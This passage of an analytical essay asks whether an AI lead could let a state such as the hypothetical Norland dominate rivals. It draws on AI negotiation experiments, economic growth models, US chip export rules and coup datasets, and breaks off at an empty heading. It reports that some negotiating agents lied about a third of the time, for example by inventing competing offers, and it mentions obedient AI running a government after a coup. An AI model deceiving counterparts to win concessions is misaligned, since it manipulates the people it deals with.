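In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured this ability with exercises from business-school courses. In a job negotiation with several terms, 23 pairs of trained students captured an average of 87% of the largest possible surplus. When OpenAI's GPT-5 played both sides, it captured 96%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 captured 80% on its own and 90% with added software that tracked the other side's interests and planned each round. The software barely helped GPT-5, so a rival with a weaker model might close much of the gap by building better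 tools around it.

These figures measure how much value two agents create together, which would benefit Velia as well as Norland. GPT-5 also matched or beat the students when it competed with them for a share of the value in a property sale and a hiring negotiation. But the students were finishing a course in negotiation, and a trade ministry could send people with decades of experience.

By the researchers' measure, the agents' lie rate was about 40% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 34% for GPT-5.2, but much lower for xAI's models. If Norland's agent invented a competing offer and Velia gave up the sea border because of it, Norland would have won the concession by manipulation, even though Velia was free to refuse.

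An actor with better AI could also run more talks at once. A foreign ministry has a limited number of experienced negotiators, and small agreements often wait years for their attention. Liang and Xu report that Walmart already uses AI agents from a company called Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. Norland could propose separate terms to each of Velia's neighbours in the same week, before they had time to agree on a common position, and use what it learned from one in its talks with the next. But a flaw in the agents would spread to every contract just as quickly, and parliaments would still approve treaties more slowly than AI could draft them.

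AI might also make commitments more believable. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that negotiators can gain by giving up their freedom to compromise. In the earlier example, the deal is worth 100 and each side has 20 without it. If Norland could make itself unable to accept less than 75, Velia would do better to take 25 than to refuse and have 20. Norland could try handing the talks to an AI agent whose instructions Velia could inspect and nobody could change. If Velia did the same and also demanded 75, they would reach no deal.

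Commitments can also help the weaker side. Velia would have less to fear from relying on Norland's AI if Norland could bind itself not to raise the price once Velia's hospitals depended on it. In either case, the commitment is hard to believe because a government can usually overrule its own software, and the other side knows this. There is also little evidence about such commitments. Liang and Xu suggest that a limit on the number of bargaining rounds, or an automatic check that rejects unprofitable contracts, could serve as a commitment, but they didn't test whether either would win better terms.

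### Stronger agents against weaker ones

In December 2025, Anthropic had AI agents trade real belongings on behalf of 69 staff volunteers from its San Francisco office, who each received $100 to spend (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). Claude interviewed the volunteers about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then posted adverts, haggled and closed deals for a week without consulting anyone.

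The company ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Employees exchanged goods from only one of the all-Opus markets, where agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The comparison between strong and weak agents comes from the two mixed markets, where the sales were simulated.

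People whose agent was Opus completed about two more deals on average than people whose agent was Haiku. For the same items, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, each roughly 13% of the average price of about $20. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no detectable difference.

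The people with weaker agents don't seem to have noticed. Participants rated the fairness of Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's 4.05, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both parties. They also ranked their results from all four markets before learning which models had represented them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus result higher and 11 ranked their Haiku result higher. This difference could easily be due to chance, but 28 people are too few to rule out a real preference. It would be more surprising if they had noticed, since people in an ordinary negotiation don't see the deal a better agent would have made.

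An earlier paper, *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern in simulated sales of cars, electronics and property. Stronger models generally got better prices, though all nine models tested are now old. The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, the average discount varied by up to 14.9 percentage points depending on the seller's model, but with GPT-3.5 as the seller, it varied by only 2.6 points depending on the buyer's. In Project Deal, by contrast, a better model was worth about the same to buyers and sellers.

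Liang and Xu's experiment supports part of this account. They had GPT-5.2 bargain with GPT-5-mini, a less capable model from the same company. GPT-5-mini got 35% of the surplus as the buyer, while GPT-5.2 got 52% when the two models swapped roles. As the seller, GPT-5.2 also held out longer before agreeing and earned $931 on average, compared with $680 for GPT-5-mini.

Capability predicted bargaining results less well when the models came from different companies. Liang and Xu paired the most capable models they tested from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in all six combinations of buyer and seller. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 67% of the surplus as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% as a seller. Gemini tended to open by demanding most of the surplus, while Qwen, when selling, added a margin to its costs and then made concessions.

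Liang and Xu conclude that a model's maker can matter more than its capability. That may be too strong, because they didn't test one company's best model against another company's weak one. All three models were among the leaders, and a large difference in capability might predict the winner much better than a small one. But the countries and companies most likely to compete for power will often be similarly matched, each with a leading model from a different developer.

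A larger comparison points the same way. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, had 13 models each bargain over prices 1,800 times with the same simulated opponent. Nearly all of them closed almost every deal that was possible, but they kept very different shares of the surplus:

| Model | Share of the available surplus |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% |
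| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 64% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19% |

GPT-4o-mini, by far the oldest of these models, did worse than a simple program that moved 1% closer to its limit with each offer. Among the newer models, the order is harder to predict. Opus 4.7 did slightly worse than the version it replaced, and GPT-5.5 did slightly worse than Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller Google model that anyone can download. Velia could therefore avoid being badly outmatched without having the world's best AI.

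It could also train a model specifically to negotiate. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, did this with Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized model that also anyone can download. They had it buy hundreds of products from a simulated seller, and after each completed deal gave it a score:

score = (budget − price paid) / (budget − seller's cost)

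With a budget of $100 and a seller's cost of $60, paying $70 would score 0.75. Exceeding the budget brought a heavy penalty, and failing to reach a deal scored zero. Before training, the model tended to open with an offer close to its budget. It soon learned to start much lower, but sellers refused, and negotiations deadlocked for a period. It then learned to defend a low offer with arguments and to make concessions when necessary. By the end of training, it won more of the surplus than leading models over ten times its size, and it did well against stronger or hostile sellers it hadn't met in training.

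General capability might still matter if both sides trained their models this way, because Norland could start from a better model. The experiment doesn't show how much that would help. But a lead in AI that comes only from bigger models could disappear in negotiations if a rival prepared more carefully.

An agent below a certain level of ability is a danger to its own side. In Liang and Xu's main experiment, the least capable models from the three companies made deals that lost one party money in 19% of cases, although they were instructed to refuse such terms. The middle group did so in 0.6% of cases, and the most capable models never did. A rival one or two steps behind the leader would probably avoid these mistakes, and a rival further behind could use ordinary software to check every contract before signing.

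### Leverage and knowledge left unused

A strong outside option helps a negotiator only if they act on it. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) simulated the sale of a house for which the buyer would pay up to $235,000 and the seller would accept as little as $225,000. People given this task typically settled at $230,000. The researchers had four small OpenAI models bargain against copies of themselves, and varied how good each side's alternatives were and how urgently it needed a deal.

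These changes had little effect on the prices the models agreed to. GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000, the worst price for the seller, even when the seller had good alternatives and plenty of time. GPT-4.1-nano typically settled at $235,000, the worst price for the buyer, even when the buyer had those advantages. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but a test of four small models from one company can't support such a general claim. Their results are most useful as a warning about handing a negotiation to a cheap agent, since Norland could build up an outside option of 60 and then waste it that way.

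Knowing more about the other side doesn't always help an AI agent bargain. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, colour and warranty. In some trials, one agent received a ranked list of the other's priorities. Sellers that had this list tended to give the buyer what it wanted and ask for little in return, whereas a good salesperson who learned that a customer badly wanted an extended warranty would offer it in return for a higher price.

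Scores ranged from 0, no better than walking away, to 1, the agent's ideal deal. When only the seller knew the other side's priorities, the buyer's average score rose from 0.65 to 0.72 and the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40. The seller's fall is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the information helped the seller. The agents' written reasoning identified the other side's priorities accurately, but they didn't build a strategy on that knowledge. For the car model examined most closely, the final price depended much more on the first price proposed than on how much either side cared about price. Making the agents write down what they would give and ask for before each offer didn't improve the deals.

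Most of these results come from Qwen3-235B, a 2025 model, so newer models might do better. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of 13 models suggests that newer ones have only partly overcome the problem. All 13 won less of the surplus when the opponent's messages contained honest clues about its attitude, apparently because friendly messages led them to concede too much. Giving Opus 4.7 accurate probabilities for the opponent's hidden limit, urgency and attitude closed only 1% of the gap between its results and those of the best strategy the researchers could calculate. Giving it the true values closed the whole gap.

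A spy who learned Velia's real limit could therefore be far more useful to Norland than an AI that made well-informed guesses about it. Better AI might help find such a secret, for instance by searching stolen or leaked documents, but the advantage would come from the secret, and a rival with good spies and ordinary AI could gain it too.

### From office sales to treaties

Project Deal involved real belongings, but the participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and the typical item cost $12. Nobody's job or security depended on the result. Anthropic describes the project as a pilot and says it didn't make the market especially competitive. The other experiments involved imaginary goods, and most of them ended after a few rounds of messages.

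Talks between companies are the closest real equivalent. Suppliers and retailers bargain over quantities and payments, as Liang and Xu's agents did, and large buyers have begun to let AI handle some of these talks. An advantage of a few per cent on thousands of contracts could help a company undercut its competitors. But companies have cost databases, spending limits and managers who must approve contracts. Liang and Xu left these out to study the models on their own. Such checks would probably catch a weak agent's worst mistakes and so narrow the gap between it and a strong one.

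Talks between states resemble the experiments much less. The parties can't easily assign a monetary value to a sea border or a defence pact, and a minister may be unable to give up half of either. An agreement may need a parliament's approval, and no court can reliably make a powerful state keep to it. Governments also negotiate with the same neighbours for decades, so a reputation for sharp practice can lose them more than they gain from one good deal. In the experiments, a deal took effect as soon as the agents agreed, and most agents never met again.

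The experiments also leave out most of what gave Norland its advantage. Liang and Xu, and Zhang and colleagues, set both sides' outside options (what each would have without a deal) to zero to isolate bargaining ability. Only a few of the tests, such as the simulated house sale, varied these options.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. In Liang and Xu's contest between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, swapping roles moved the split by 17 percentage points, so having the better model was worth about 8.5 points of the surplus. Suppose, generously, that the same figure applied to Norland and Velia. Their joint value is 150 and their outside options are 60 and 20, which leaves a surplus of 70. Norland would get 58.5% of that surplus instead of half, ending up with 101 instead of 95. Velia would get 49 instead of 55, slightly less than the 50 it started with.

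Norland's better agent would therefore be worth about 6, enough to turn Velia's small absolute gain into a small loss. By Nash's rule, the rise in Norland's outside option from 20 to 60 was worth 20. Velia could offset its weaker agent by raising its own outside option from 20 to about 30, so it could gain more by finding a second supplier than by hiring a better negotiator.

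## Whether rivals would be left without alternatives

Velia may not be able to find a second supplier, which would help it more than a better negotiator would. Norland could leave Velia without alternatives by outgrowing every other country until no one else had much to sell, or by rationing its chips and models long before its economy was that large. Davidson's essay for Forethought explains how one country might outgrow the rest, and recent American export policy shows how hard rationing can be.

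### How a leader could outgrow the world

By Davidson's rough figures, countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes don't change, so one that is eight times the size of the other today will still be eight times its size in a century.

Davidson thinks growth would behave differently if AI and robots could do both mental and physical work. The wealth they produced could then buy more of them. He represents this feedback with a formula:

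Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Y0 is a country's starting output, t is time, and k is how strongly output feeds back into growth. Under the formula, a country's growth rate is always k times its current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose the leader starts with output of 2, its rival starts with 1, and k is 0.01. By t = 40, the leader's output is 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10, and the rival's is 1 / (1 − 0.4), or about 1.67.

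| Time | Leader's output | Rival's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 20 | 3.33 | 1.25 | 73% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 86% |
| 45 | 20 | 1.82 | 92% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 98% |

The rival gets richer throughout, and most of the change in shares of output comes late. At t = 50 the formula gives the leader infinite output, so it must become inaccurate before then. Davidson expects growth to end eventually at the limits of technology. He estimates that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to produce nearly everything before growth ends, and he thinks it could eventually double in weeks.

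Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly. If they are right, the formula doesn't apply. A better AI industry might give the leader a one-off gain in its share of world output, but a larger economy would not grow faster just because it was larger.

### Trade, supply chains and copying

Even if growth did speed up in this way, a leader and a rival that trade freely can each use what the other produces, so their growth depends on the size of their combined economy. The advantage of size then belongs to trading blocs, which is why Davidson says a leader needs more than half of world output.

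He argues that the United States could go from a quarter of world output to about 70% if its share rose as much as Britain's did during the industrial revolution. It could also act with its allies, since together they already produce more than half. A country or bloc with more than half of world output could grow faster than the rest even without trading with them, so it could refuse any trade that let them catch up.

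However, no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on many other specialised suppliers, and if the United States cut itself off, it would have to rediscover much of what these firms know. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might reduce every country's output by two thirds. A leader with 60% of world output would then still have 60%. He thinks the leader might accept a brief loss in return for lasting dominance, or reduce its trade gradually to avoid a sudden fall.

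This reply works only if both sides lose roughly the same proportion of their output. Suppose the leader produces 60 units and everyone else produces 40. If the leader falls to 20 while the others fall only to 25, its share drops to 44% and the others together produce more than it does. Countries that control an essential machine or material would therefore have some leverage over the leader, at least until it learned to make a replacement.

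Davidson finds technological diffusion, the spread of the leader's technology to others, the most convincing objection. He gives a reason to expect a lot of it even without theft. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so if an American AI designed a better robot, the quickest way to make money from the design might be to have the AI teach workers at an existing German factory to build it. The robots would then be in Germany, where they could build the next generation.

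A single American AI company could charge the German manufacturer almost everything its advice was worth, but competition among several companies would lower the price and might let the manufacturer keep most of the gains. Davidson leaves open whether American companies could later buy up the foreign factories, or tell their AI systems not to help foreign firms copy a design.

The formula gives a rough idea of how much copying it would take to stop a leader from pulling away. If copying always closes half of the gap between the two countries' growth rates, then by t = 40 the rival's output is about 3.1 instead of 1.67, and the leader's share is 76% instead of 86%. The leader still pulls away, but more slowly. To hold its share, the rival has to grow as fast as the leader. Japan and China grew even faster than the leader when they were catching up in the twentieth century. Copying would have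 to keep the rival's growth equal to the leader's even while the leader was trying to prevent copying.

Preventing it would slow American growth, and Davidson adds that shutting out other democracies would conflict with many Americans' values. He can imagine a small group doing it after a coup, because obedient AI systems could run the government and much of the economy for them. But that would not be prevailing without force.

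Davidson has two further replies to the worry that a winning bloc would set a precedent for its own break-up. The bloc's members might use AI to make binding promises not to split, or they might accept that risk, as people who stage coups do.

His conclusion therefore still depends on the leader having more than half of world output and making a concerted effort to block diffusion. He is "pretty unsure" whether diffusion would keep a leading country or bloc below 90% of world output.

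A lead gained this way might not last, because other countries could catch up once the leading country reached the limits of technology. Davidson thinks that country could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. This is by far the most speculative part of his argument.

Davidson also considers a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI. It would need to control more factories, machines and other physical capital than the rest of the world, whose capital he values at about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion and had nine months before a competitor caught up, its capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson estimates that capital would double once a year just after AI matches human workers, which would leave the company with about $1.7 trillion after nine months.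 He later decided that the nine months should start after a burst of improvement in the AI itself, which makes fast doubling more plausible, but he still considers the outcome unlikely. The company's government would also have strong security reasons to intervene.

### What the United States got for its chips

A leader can use AI access to bargain if it controls something its rivals can't easily replace, such as the most advanced chips, even if it doesn't have most of the world's output. The United States has restricted China's access to these chips since 2022, so its recent dealings with China are a fairly direct test of how much bargaining power such control gives.

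In December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, Donald Trump announced that he would allow sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip for training and running AI models, and of a similar AMD chip. In return, the US government would collect a 25% fee, according to JD Supra (2026). Measured against the previous three years, this was an offer, although Washington had created the shortage it would relieve.

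The detailed terms appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau, which licenses American exports, had previously presumed that it would refuse such sales. It now considers each application separately, provided that:

- the sales don't delay orders from American customers or take up factory capacity needed for them;
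- shipments of a chip to China stay at or below half the number shipped to customers in the United States;
- the buyer screens its own customers to keep out unauthorised users;
- an independent American laboratory tests the chips before export.

These terms protect American supply and security, and the fee brings in money. None of them requires China to change its policies, which is what Norland asked Velia to do. Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for export controls, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months, arguing that keeping American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors.

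Washington still rationed the chips. Companies asked to send 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the administration approved 879,000, or about 26%, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Tencent's allocation was 150,000 and Alibaba's was 75,000. Both are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged links to China's military, so the administration seems to have considered more than keeping chips away from such firms.

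But Beijing then refused to let in most of the H200 chips that the US had approved for sale to China. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because China had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several major Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips and related products in the quarter that ended on October 25, and then stopped shipping them without giving a reason.

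A 25% charge on those sales would have brought Washington at most about $600 million. Washington also hoped China would keep relying on American technology, but that depended on Beijing's cooperation. Although Chinese companies badly wanted more computing power, their government preferred to limit imports and reduce dependence on American suppliers. Velia's ministers could make the same choice if they feared what Norland might demand in six years.

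China is an unusually strong customer, with a large chip industry of its own to build up. A small country might have no prospect of building one and would find it much harder to refuse the chips. So although Beijing's refusal shows that a rival can resist this kind of leverage, most rivals might not be able to.

### Closing the gaps

A buyer that can't import chips may be able to rent them. A Chinese company could pay to run its models over the internet at a data centre in Malaysia. In November 2026, the United States moved to restrict this too. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new rule that requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a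 US arms embargo.

The threshold is the computing power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This is less than a tenth of the 10,000 H200s that several Chinese companies had each received. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner later starts renting them out in this way, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A supplier can therefore keep some control over a chip long after selling it, if it can find out how the chip is being used.

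The same rule affects countries that aren't rivals of the United States. American law already required licences to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials think chips sent there are more likely than usual to reach forbidden users. Malaysia's trade minister said the same month that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Washington wants this sort of cooperation, but sending advanced chips to Malaysia still requires a licence.

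Chips going to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, as long as the exporter reports them. American firms could therefore find it easier than local ones to build data centres in these five countries. The countries would still get the computing power, but a foreign company would own more of it, which could make them more dependent than if they had bought the chips themselves.

Washington also says it could impose measures such as import restrictions on governments that tolerate evasion. This is a threat if the government would otherwise have kept its normal access to the American market. Trying to control AI through attractive offers to one country can thus lead to coercing another, because the offers are worth little if the chips are available elsewhere.

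An earlier American plan for rationing AI among friendly countries failed. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted the world into tiers with different access to chips. Companies, American partners and allies objected, according to Morrison Foerster. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026. Davidson expected roughly this outcome when a country's companies want to sell and its allies want to buy.

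The withdrawn rule would also have controlled exports of some models' weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. Without it, much more depends on what developers decide to release. They can keep their best models for their own use, as Hadshar noted, or sell access while keeping the weights on their own computers. Customers can lose that access overnight, but they could keep running a model if they had downloaded its weights.

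### How much open models help

Developers give away the weights of many good models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that these open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. With a gap that short, Norland couldn't charge Velia much for access to its best model if Velia only wanted help with translation or tax forms, because Velia could use a free model that was nearly as good or wait about four months for one that matched it.

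For some purposes, a four-month lead would matter a great deal. If two countries are looking for weaknesses in each other's computer systems, the one that finds them first may gain an advantage the other can't reverse. The lead would also matter more if AI began to improve much faster. Today, a country four months ahead might have only slightly better AI. But if its economy doubled every four months, the leader would have an economy twice the size of that of a rival following the same path.

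The supply of open models also depends on developers continuing to release them. A developer might stop if it overtook its competitors or if its government objected. Some open models may also be trained on answers from the leader's models, which their developers can get as customers. If Norland kept its best model entirely private, other developers could not train on its answers, and the gap between that model and the best one Velia could download might grow without anyone outside Norland being able to measure it.

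A model also needs chips to run on. Velia could download a model in an afternoon and still lack the computing power to serve every hospital in the country. This makes chips a better bargaining tool than models. A factory that makes advanced chips takes years to build and depends on suppliers in several countries, and border guards can stop a shipment of chips far more easily than they can stop a file from being sent.

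Under Nash's rule, Velia benefits even from alternatives it never uses. A modest national data centre running a free model could get Velia a better price from Norland, even if the ministers still sign the deal.

### How rivals could respond

China's import limits are one example of a rival choosing to build its own AI industry. Davidson expects China to benefit from TSMC's innovations as it builds its own supply chain. A leader that rations access can encourage rivals to build their own industries. A country has little reason to spend billions on inferior chips if it trusts its supplier, but once it has lost access, it may keep funding its own industry even after the supplier restores it. The leader may therefore lose some of its leverage each time it withholds something.

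Countries too small to do this could pool their money for chips and data centres, or refuse to sign separate deals with the leader. Their coalition would be strongest if it included a country that makes something the leader can't do without. ASML's chipmaking machines, for example, would give the Netherlands more influence over an AI leader than the size of the Dutch economy suggests. But the leader would then have a strong reason to offer the Dutch an especially good deal, and if they accepted, it could ignore the rest of the coalition much more easily.

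Rivals could also retaliate by withholding materials or closing their markets to the leader's companies. They could even go to war to stop the leader while they still had a chance of winning. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines this danger for the United States. It doesn't assume that AI would let the United States dominate its adversaries. To do that, the United States would have to protect itself from an unacceptable retaliatory attack. Russia and North Korea have far smaller economies, but their nuclear weapons prevent the United States from dictating to them. An adversary might still attack if it believed, even wrongly, that it would soon lose its ability to retaliate.

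Researchers disagree widely about how likely such a war is, but it seems more likely if Norland's strategy works well. Even if Norland's economic growth breaks no rules, Velia might tolerate cheap AI services and a growing trade deficit for years, then become frightened when it concludes that it will soon be unable to refuse anything Norland asks.

### Promising restraint

Patell and Guest suggest that a leading state could lower this risk by credibly promising not to use its AI to threaten other countries' survival, which they call "trampling". Adversaries would have to expect the state to keep this promise even when breaking it would be easy.

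A government can't prove its good intentions to a rival by spending money. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 by dominating a rival, and it spends 30 now on a gesture of peace. It will end up with 70 if it later dominates the rival and −30 if it holds back, so it makes the gesture, waits until it is strong enough, and goes ahead. A peaceful government would have made the same gesture, so the gesture doesn't help the rival tell which kind it faces.

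A better approach is for the government to deposit the money where it will lose it only if it breaks the promise. If going ahead is worth 100 to the aggressive government, it still gains 70 with 30 at stake, but it would lose 20 with 120 at stake, so it holds back. Public promises can work similarly because breaking them damages a country's reputation, but Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a country that dominated the world would need its reputation less.

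They identify two further problems. First, AI could change how well a given penalty deters. If AI made the leader ten times richer, and trampling a rival became worth 1,000, a penalty of 120 would no longer deter the leader. Second, governments change. A rival may trust a government's present leaders and still worry about how power will change them or who will replace them.

One proposal is for the United States to house a large number of chips in a country over which it has little control, and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy them. Unlike a cash deposit, the chips would remain useful while they served as a guarantee, so the arrangement could continue indefinitely. But the chips might be worth too little to keep the United States to its promise, and a dominant state might be able to take them back by force. The arrangement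 would also require the United States to give up control over chips abroad just when its export rules are extending that control.

A state could instead try to make trampling impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. Nobody yet knows how to make AI refuse reliably, and a rival would also need proof that the state had no secret system without the restriction. Even an AI that refused to design weapons might help with ordinary research that made new weapons possible, or help build a successor that didn't refuse. Simpler measures include regular diplomacy, appointing officials with a record of restraint and giving Congress more say over the use of force. Each is weak alone, but several together might reassure an adversary somewhat.

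Partial reassurance could be enough to prevent war because adversaries are uncertain too. Suppose a rival would lose 100 if it were trampled and 30 if it fought a preventive war. If war would certainly remove the danger, the rival would prefer war once the chance of being trampled rose above 30%. Suppose it sees a 70% chance that dominance is possible, a 70% chance that the leader would achieve it if so, and a 70% chance that the leader would then trample the rival. The combined chance is about 34%, so the rival goes to war. If the leader's promises reduce the last figure to 50%, the combined chance falls to about 25% and the rival waits.

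Patell and Guest conclude that restraint would be very hard to demonstrate to a rival that was sure of the leader's power and hostile intentions, but more feasible if the rival had a realistic degree of uncertainty. But their idea of restraint is narrow. Norland could keep a promise never to threaten Velia's survival and still bargain Velia into giving up its defence pact and its claim to the sea border. To protect Velia from that, Norland would have to make a more modest promise that required a greater sacrifice, such as continuing to supply Velia's hospitals during a dispute. It could make the promise believable by placing the chips and a copy of the model inside Velia, where Norland couldn't switch them off.

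## Whether these methods are harder to detect than a coup

Velia could answer Norland's articles, look for another AI supplier or join a coalition, but only if its ministers realise in time what Norland is doing. A coup is easy to recognise because the plotters have to remove a leader and take over, but a publicity campaign or a service contract can look like ordinary politics or business for years.

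Detection can mean several things, however. An observer may want to establish that something happened, who did it, that AI made the difference, or that it was wrong:

| What to establish | Coup | Covert persuasion campaign | Lopsided bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| That something happened | Obvious once it begins | Often difficult | Easy, unless the terms are secret |
| Who did it | Usually clear, though foreign backers may hide | Difficult, because the accounts are false | Easy, because the parties signed |
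| That AI made the difference | Difficult if AI only helped with planning | Very difficult, because opinions change for many reasons | Very difficult, because nobody sees the deal that ordinary negotiators would have reached |
| That it was wrong | Easy to show that it was illegal | Easier if the campaign lied, disputed if it told the truth | Disputed, unless there was a threat or a lie |

How much an observer needs to know depends on their purpose. If Velia can prove that Norland's officials spread false stories, it can complain whether or not AI wrote them. Someone who wants to know whether an AI lead brings power also has to show that Norland would have achieved less without that lead.

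### Why researchers can count coups

In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne (2011) define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the chief executive. An attempt counts even if nobody dies, and it succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. By this definition, the Soviet officials who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed.

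The two researchers began with 14 earlier datasets, which listed a total of 2,141 possible coups. After merging duplicates, they checked the remaining 1,259 against newspapers and other records, and rejected nearly two-thirds. They found no evidence that 171 of the events had happened, and others turned out to be rebellions, popular protests or assassination attempts by outsiders. Their final list has 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded.

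Powell and Thyne still update their list of coups. They provisionally added a coup attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, the day it happened, and planned to record the outcome within a week. Other lists differ somewhat. The Cline Center, a social research institute which keeps its own list, added 67 events in one revision. But researchers can settle most of these differences by checking what happened on a particular day. No list of covert AI campaigns could be nearly as complete.

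Coups are easy to detect only once they begin, though. Powell and Thyne left out plots and rumours because large news organisations often miss them and governments invent or exaggerate plots to justify repression. In October 2000, for example, Haiti's government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot, but nobody had tried to seize power. The Cline Center does record conspiracies in a separate category, but only those that somebody reported, so nobody knows how many groups of officers have planned a coup and quietly given up.

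A coup in preparation may be as well hidden as a covert persuasion campaign, and AI might make such plots harder to discover. Forethought points out that a group with advanced AI could develop weapons without employing people who might expose the project. But coup plotters eventually have to act in public, whereas Norland's campaign could succeed without anyone ever learning of it.

Powell and Thyne also excluded 45 events because the attempt to remove the leader was legal, and 52 because the leader was seizing extra power. An actor who gained control of a country through elections, advice and contracts wouldn't appear in their data.

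### Legal changes that experts dispute

Researchers find it harder to agree about leaders who gain power by lawful steps. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) describes "executive aggrandizement", in which some elected leaders weaken, one after another, the courts, legislatures and media that could restrain them. The leader puts each change to some kind of vote or decrees it legally, and can then claim that the public wanted it. According to Bermeo, this is now more common than suspending the constitution outright.

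Turkey is one of her main examples. In 2010, voters approved about two dozen constitutional changes, including one that let the president name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law gave the justice minister more power over the bodies that oversee judges, and more than 3,000 judges lost their positions within six months. In Ecuador, 82% of voters supported President Rafael Correa's proposal for an assembly to write a new constitution. The assembly then sent Congress into permanent recess and took over its work.

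Bermeo explains why opponents struggle to respond. Healthy democracies also change their election and media laws, so it is often hard to prove that a particular change has a harmful purpose. Some of the institutions that leaders weaken have protected corrupt politicians or ruthless media owners. Gradual changes also lack what she calls the "bright spark" that unites people in opposition.

Norland could gain control over Velia in a similar way. Velia's health ministry might buy translation software one year and its tax office might buy an auditing system the next, each for good reasons. No single contract would be worth a protest, and an official who opposed one might seem to oppose better hospitals.

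Researchers disagree about how much democracy has declined. Little and Meng (2023), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, compared experts' ratings of countries with more objective indicators and found more decline in the ratings. The experts might have become too pessimistic, or leaders might have turned to subtler methods that objective indicators miss. Little and Meng couldn't rule out a major decline that only expert judgement can detect, but they thought the existing evidence didn't justify believing in one. Defenders of the expert ratings reply that apparently objective indicators also depend on judgement. The dispute was still unresolved in 2025, when Crasnow's *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science* examined what each side meant by objectivity.

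Claims about hidden AI influence are hard to test. If polls, trade figures and election results show nothing unusual, the influence may be too subtle to appear in them, or it may not exist. Someone who treats a lack of evidence as a sign of successful concealment could believe in such influence whatever the data showed.

Slow change gives people longer to notice and respond. Bermeo argues that opponents can win back power as long as some real electoral competition survives, and cites the Venezuelan opposition's large victory in the 2015 legislative elections. But noticing the problem and winning a vote were not enough in Venezuela, because within two years the government had created a rival assembly that took over the legislature's powers.

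### The Reddit experiment

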